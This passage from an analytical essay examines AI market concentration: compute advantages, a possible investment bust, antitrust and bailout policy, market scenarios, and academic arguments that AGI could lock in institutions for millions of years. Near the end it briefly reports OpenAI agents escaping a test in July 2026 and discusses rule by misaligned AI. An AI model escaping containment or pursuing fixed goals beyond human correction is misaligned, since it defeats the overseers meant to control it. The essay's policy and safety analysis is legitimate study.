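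More efficient methods don't necessarily help followers overtake leaders, because leaders can use them too. If a discovery makes everyone's chips ten times as productive, a lab with ten times as many chips as its rival keeps its tenfold advantage. Followers could compete more easily at the frontier if extra compute stopped being worth much. On the scaling estimate from 2020, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute makes errors about 12% larger. If a new method halved the exponent on compute in that estimate, the difference would shrink to about 6%, and many customers might stop paying for it. No one can plan when such a discovery will happen, and the rising cost of frontier training suggests that the leading labs don't expect it soon.

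### A financial bust

Railways are the usual precedent for an AI crash. Fortune (2026) counts three American railway booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at nearly 5% of national output. AI investment may be larger relative to output over a full cycle. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American data-centre spending will reach $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That is 3.63% of output a year, compared with 2.24% for railways between 1870 and 1890. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, has warned that the canal, railway and internet booms all ended with falling investment and a recession, according to Axios' *The AI boom's historical warning* (2026).

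Mint's *If AI boom turns into a total bust* (2026) reports that by late 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index had lost more than $4 trillion in value in one week, and a fund of chipmakers' shares had fallen 42% from its summer peak. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, isn't sure this is the turning point. He thinks a burst AI bubble would almost certainly cause a recession, with unemployment staying high for several years.

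Some people hope an AI bust would leave something useful behind. The Indian Express' *The AI bubble has lost its bubble-blower. But don't grieve just yet* suggests that idle data centres could be used for drug discovery and climate research, much as the surplus fibre-optic cable of the dot-com years later made internet access cheap. Developers short of chips would also learn to manage with fewer. Kshirsagar is more doubtful, because railway track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, whereas chips age within years. He thinks open-weight models might prove more valuable than the hardware.

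Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash could instead strengthen a lock-in. He argues in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings, November 2026) that a railway-style bust could let the dominant companies absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

The railway record partly supports him. Kshirsagar reports that the industry consolidated after the panic of 1873, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the mileage. That consolidation took about thirty years and more than one crash. J.P. Morgan assembled the Southern Railway, one of Kshirsagar's examples, only in 1894, after the panic of 1893. The railway owners also struggled to pay their debts, because much of the benefit went to farmers who could now reach distant markets. Kshirsagar fears that cloud companies will keep more of the gains,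 since they charge for each use of a model and can compete with their own customers.

Whether an AI bust would have the same effect depends on who runs out of money. The business scholar Andy Wu considers the big technology companies well insulated, according to Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), and the AI Now Institute likewise expects their wealth to carry them through short-term losses. They are less insulated than they were, however. In Senate testimony, West (2026) cited a Morgan Stanley projection that these companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 and generate only half of that in cash. The independent labs are more exposed. If Anthropic's revenue stopped growing, it could not meet its purchase commitments, and Google and Amazon, which already own part of it, would be obvious rescuers.

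A slump would also slow the growth that makes market shares easy to lose. If the world's AI compute grew by only 20% a year, a company that owned a quarter of it and stopped buying chips would still have almost 21% a year later, compared with 7.6% at the recent growth rate.

American law would not automatically allow Google to buy a failing Anthropic. Under the failing-firm defence, a merger that would normally be illegal may go ahead if the target would otherwise disappear. Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) explains that the target must face a grave probability of failure and have little or no prospect of recovering through bankruptcy. It must also have made a real effort to find a buyer that would do less harm to competition.

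The FTC applied this standard in 2026 to Fairfield Medical Center, a struggling Ohio hospital that wanted to join the state's largest health system. After staff objected, Fairfield searched again and found a partner with no hospital in the area. Legal 500's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman and a fellow commissioner warned that "financial distress is not a blank check". A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars would find far fewer alternative buyers than a rural hospital did. A rival might not need a merger to get a lab's staff and models. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and licensed its models without buying the company.

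Regulators can move quickly when they want to, but breaking up a company doesn't always change who controls it. In 1902 the US government sued Northern Securities, a holding company that combined competing railways in the north-west, and the Supreme Court upheld its dissolution two years later. The shareholders received stock in the separate railways, so much the same people stayed in control.

A bailout would protect incumbents more directly. Sherer, in *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, urges politicians to prepare to refuse one. Refusing would be easier if they had already decided what should happen to a bankrupt lab's models, staff and data centres. For compute, Wheeler's warning seems more convincing than the hope that a bust would be useful, because companies with cash could buy what the others had to sell. The answer is less clear for models, because people who had already downloaded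 open weights would still have them after a bankruptcy.

### Four possible markets

Much of this depends on what kind of market AI becomes. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) considers the market's structure unsettled and builds four scenarios by varying how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| | Building a model is cheap | Building a model is expensive |
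|---|---|---|
| Models are interchangeable | Generic AI: many companies catch up, and value moves to applications and distribution | Brent Crude AI: a few giant producers sell much the same thing, and value collects in infrastructure |
| Models stay distinct | Specialized Frontiers: different firms lead in different fields, thanks to their own data | Big AI: more compute keeps buying better models, and a few labs earn high profits |

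Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the frontier labs' valuations. Today's market seems to lie between Big AI and Brent Crude, since reaching the frontier is very expensive but cheaper models are only months behind.

The four scenarios have more in common than "unsettled" suggests. Chip and compute providers do well in all of them, and each scenario risks excessive concentration somewhere in the supply chain. So Gahntz's uncertainty is mainly about who will profit from models and the products built on them. The two questions are related, because models are more likely to become interchangeable if many companies can afford to build them.

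Gahntz recommends policies that would help in most or all of the scenarios. Governments could require AI products to work with one another, make it cheaper to change cloud provider, buy from smaller suppliers, and attach conditions to public spending on AI. CFG, a European think tank, used the same approach to choose twenty policies that perform well across five scenarios, from a plateau in AI progress to a takeoff in which AI systems automate their own improvement.

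### Keeping options open

The general case for such policies is that governments should avoid decisions they cannot easily reverse while they know so little. Winter and Bullock call their version "radical optionality". They argue that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that its military uses will make some government oversight unavoidable. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years. They therefore conclude that governments should spend almost without limit on the capacity to regulate, while avoiding heavy regulation for now.

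People who favor holding back on early regulation argue mainly that governments have been very bad at predicting how technologies will develop, so early rules often miss their target. For example, in 1992 Congress passed a law on home audio recording that personal computers soon made largely obsolete. Path dependence makes such mistakes worse, because regulatory regimes are hard to change once adopted.

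Waiting can be the better choice even if it does some harm. Suppose a government must choose between two kinds of AI rule, each equally likely to be right, and changing course later would cost $40 billion. Choosing now has an expected cost of $20 billion, because there is a 50% chance of having to switch. Waiting two years to find out which rule is better costs $10 billion, so the government should wait.

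But the delay also gives companies time to entrench themselves. If they became able to block any rule, and going without one cost a further $60 billion, then waiting would be worse as soon as the chance of this exceeded one in six:

$10 billion + p × $60 billion > $20 billion when p > 1/6.

Wheeler makes a more general version of this objection in *Governing the AI Transition* (2026), where he writes that without rules, companies can act unilaterally in their own interest. But he concedes that legislators tend to define the future by what they know today, so his view is closer to Winter and Bullock's than it first appears.

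Winter and Bullock do recommend some action, and an agency with skilled staff and good information would be harder to outmanoeuvre. But expertise alone wouldn't stop businesses from signing ten-year contracts or storing years of work in systems they can't leave. RAND's simulations also suggest that expertise alone isn't enough, since action against a runaway lead worked best when it came early. Winter and Bullock's strategy would be stronger if it included rules on switching and interoperability, which preserve customers' options as well as the government's.

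### How advanced AI could close the ways out

All these ways out rely on people the dominant group does not control: judges, foreign governments, inventors, investors and voters. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AGI could remove that reliance. They define AGI as AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. With it, an institution could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They mainly claim that this is feasible, and say little about how likely it is.

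The institution would first have to record what it wants. Constitutions are too short to settle every new case, and the people who write them die. An AGI that understood the original goals could keep judging how they apply to situations nobody had foreseen. Digital error correction detects and repairs small faults, so the AGI's makers could copy it exactly and store the copies in many places. If each of ten copies had an independent 1% chance of destruction every year, and the institution replaced any that it lost, the chance of losing all ten in the same year would be 0.01¹⁰, or about one in 100 trillion over a million years. This calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy all the copies at once.

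The institution would also have to carry out its goals faithfully. This requires solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Even a system that starts out aligned might change as it learns. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting the original version to review important decisions, resetting systems often, and letting several copies vote. Voting works well against random errors, but it would not help if all the copies had the same flaw. If each of three copies had an independent 10% chance of misjudging a case, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time.

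Human regimes can change when new leaders want different things from the old ones, whereas AI systems need not age or die. How much this matters is disputed. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg suggesting that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing. Replacing soldiers and police with loyal AI systems might do more to keep a regime in power, since many rulers fall when their own forces stop obeying them.

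Finally, the institution would have to resist its rivals. Finnveden and colleagues assume that it already dominates the world economically and militarily, for instance because most of the major powers agreed to create it. It could then build far more AI systems than its opponents and monitor those opponents closely enough to stop them from building weapons or a competing power. Antitrust courts could not break up such an institution, and other states would be too weak to enter the market against its wishes.

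Finnveden and colleagues find the arguments about storing goals and staying dominant solid, but are less sure about alignment and drift. They are most confident that stability could last millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology.

### MacAskill's estimate

The philosopher William MacAskill builds on this in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), which lists further ways early events could shape the distant future. People might live indefinitely and keep their power. They might design AI systems, or even children, to share their values, in which case a dictator wouldn't need to spy on anybody. If technology made defence much easier than attack, whoever held territory or resources then could keep them.

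A government could make temporary control permanent by repeatedly extending it. MacAskill imagines a world government that can expect to stay in power for 10 years and uses that time to secure another 20, then another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks reaching it may already be possible.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, with most of the reduction coming from causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so this is a smaller change than it may sound. If the standard deviation, the ordinary measure of spread, is now 100, it would fall to

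100 × √(2/3) ≈ 82.

Most of the uncertainty would remain. The estimate is also a personal judgement rather than a calculation, and MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen. He adds that even a world dictator might give up power or change his values after reflecting on them.

### From a decade to forever

An arrangement that people can't change for ten years may still be far from permanent. If it has the same chance of ending every year, it has an even chance of lasting ten years when that annual risk is 6.7%. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the annual risk must be about one in 1.4 million. Evidence that an AI company will be hard to dislodge by 2036 is therefore almost no evidence that its annual risk is that low.

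Escape velocity could close that gap, because the annual risk falls as control improves. In MacAskill's example, each period is twice as long as the one before. A government with a 90% chance of surviving each period would have a 12% chance of surviving twenty of them, which would take more than ten million years. This assumption is very demanding, because the annual risk would have to fall to about one in 50 million by the twentieth period.

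Competition between powers is one reason to doubt that the risk would fall so far. A company that dominated American AI would still face the American government and China. MacAskill thinks a small lead could become decisive if AI began improving itself very fast, but in the commercial market followers have so far stayed within months of the leaders. Two powers might also use AI systems that both could inspect to enforce a permanent treaty, or reach a stalemate in which neither could conquer the other. Such a stalemate is possible in principle, but MacAskill acknowledges that defensive advantages have always been temporary.

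MacAskill gives examples of regimes that tried to entrench themselves through purges, including Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. They show that rulers often want lasting control. But foreign armies removed the Nazis after 12 years and the Khmer Rouge after less than four, so they also show that keeping control depends heavily on having no strong rivals.

Unreliable alignment is a harder objection to answer. OpenAI could not keep its own agents inside a test in July 2026, and a ruler would be reckless to hand an army to systems like those. Finnveden and colleagues accept that alignment is unsolved, but reply that if people keep building more capable systems without solving it, the result may be rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. That is a good reason not to find alignment failures reassuring, but it does not show that a particular company or government could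 fix its own goals in place. Misaligned systems might not keep stable goals either.

The safest ways for an institution to prevent drift include refusing to expose its AI systems to unfamiliar ideas and halting research that might change their values. A country that did this would fall behind rivals that kept experimenting, so these methods are practical mainly for an institution that no longer has rivals, perhaps a world government. Even then, Finnveden and colleagues admit that they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

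Permanent lock-in remains possible despite these objections, and it is more plausible after a long period of undisputed dominance than before one. The AI industry is far from that point, because selling the best models and owning the most chips does not give a company loyal armed forces or power over other countries. A government would have to provide those, or the company would have to take them, and today either route would require the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers who can still refuse.
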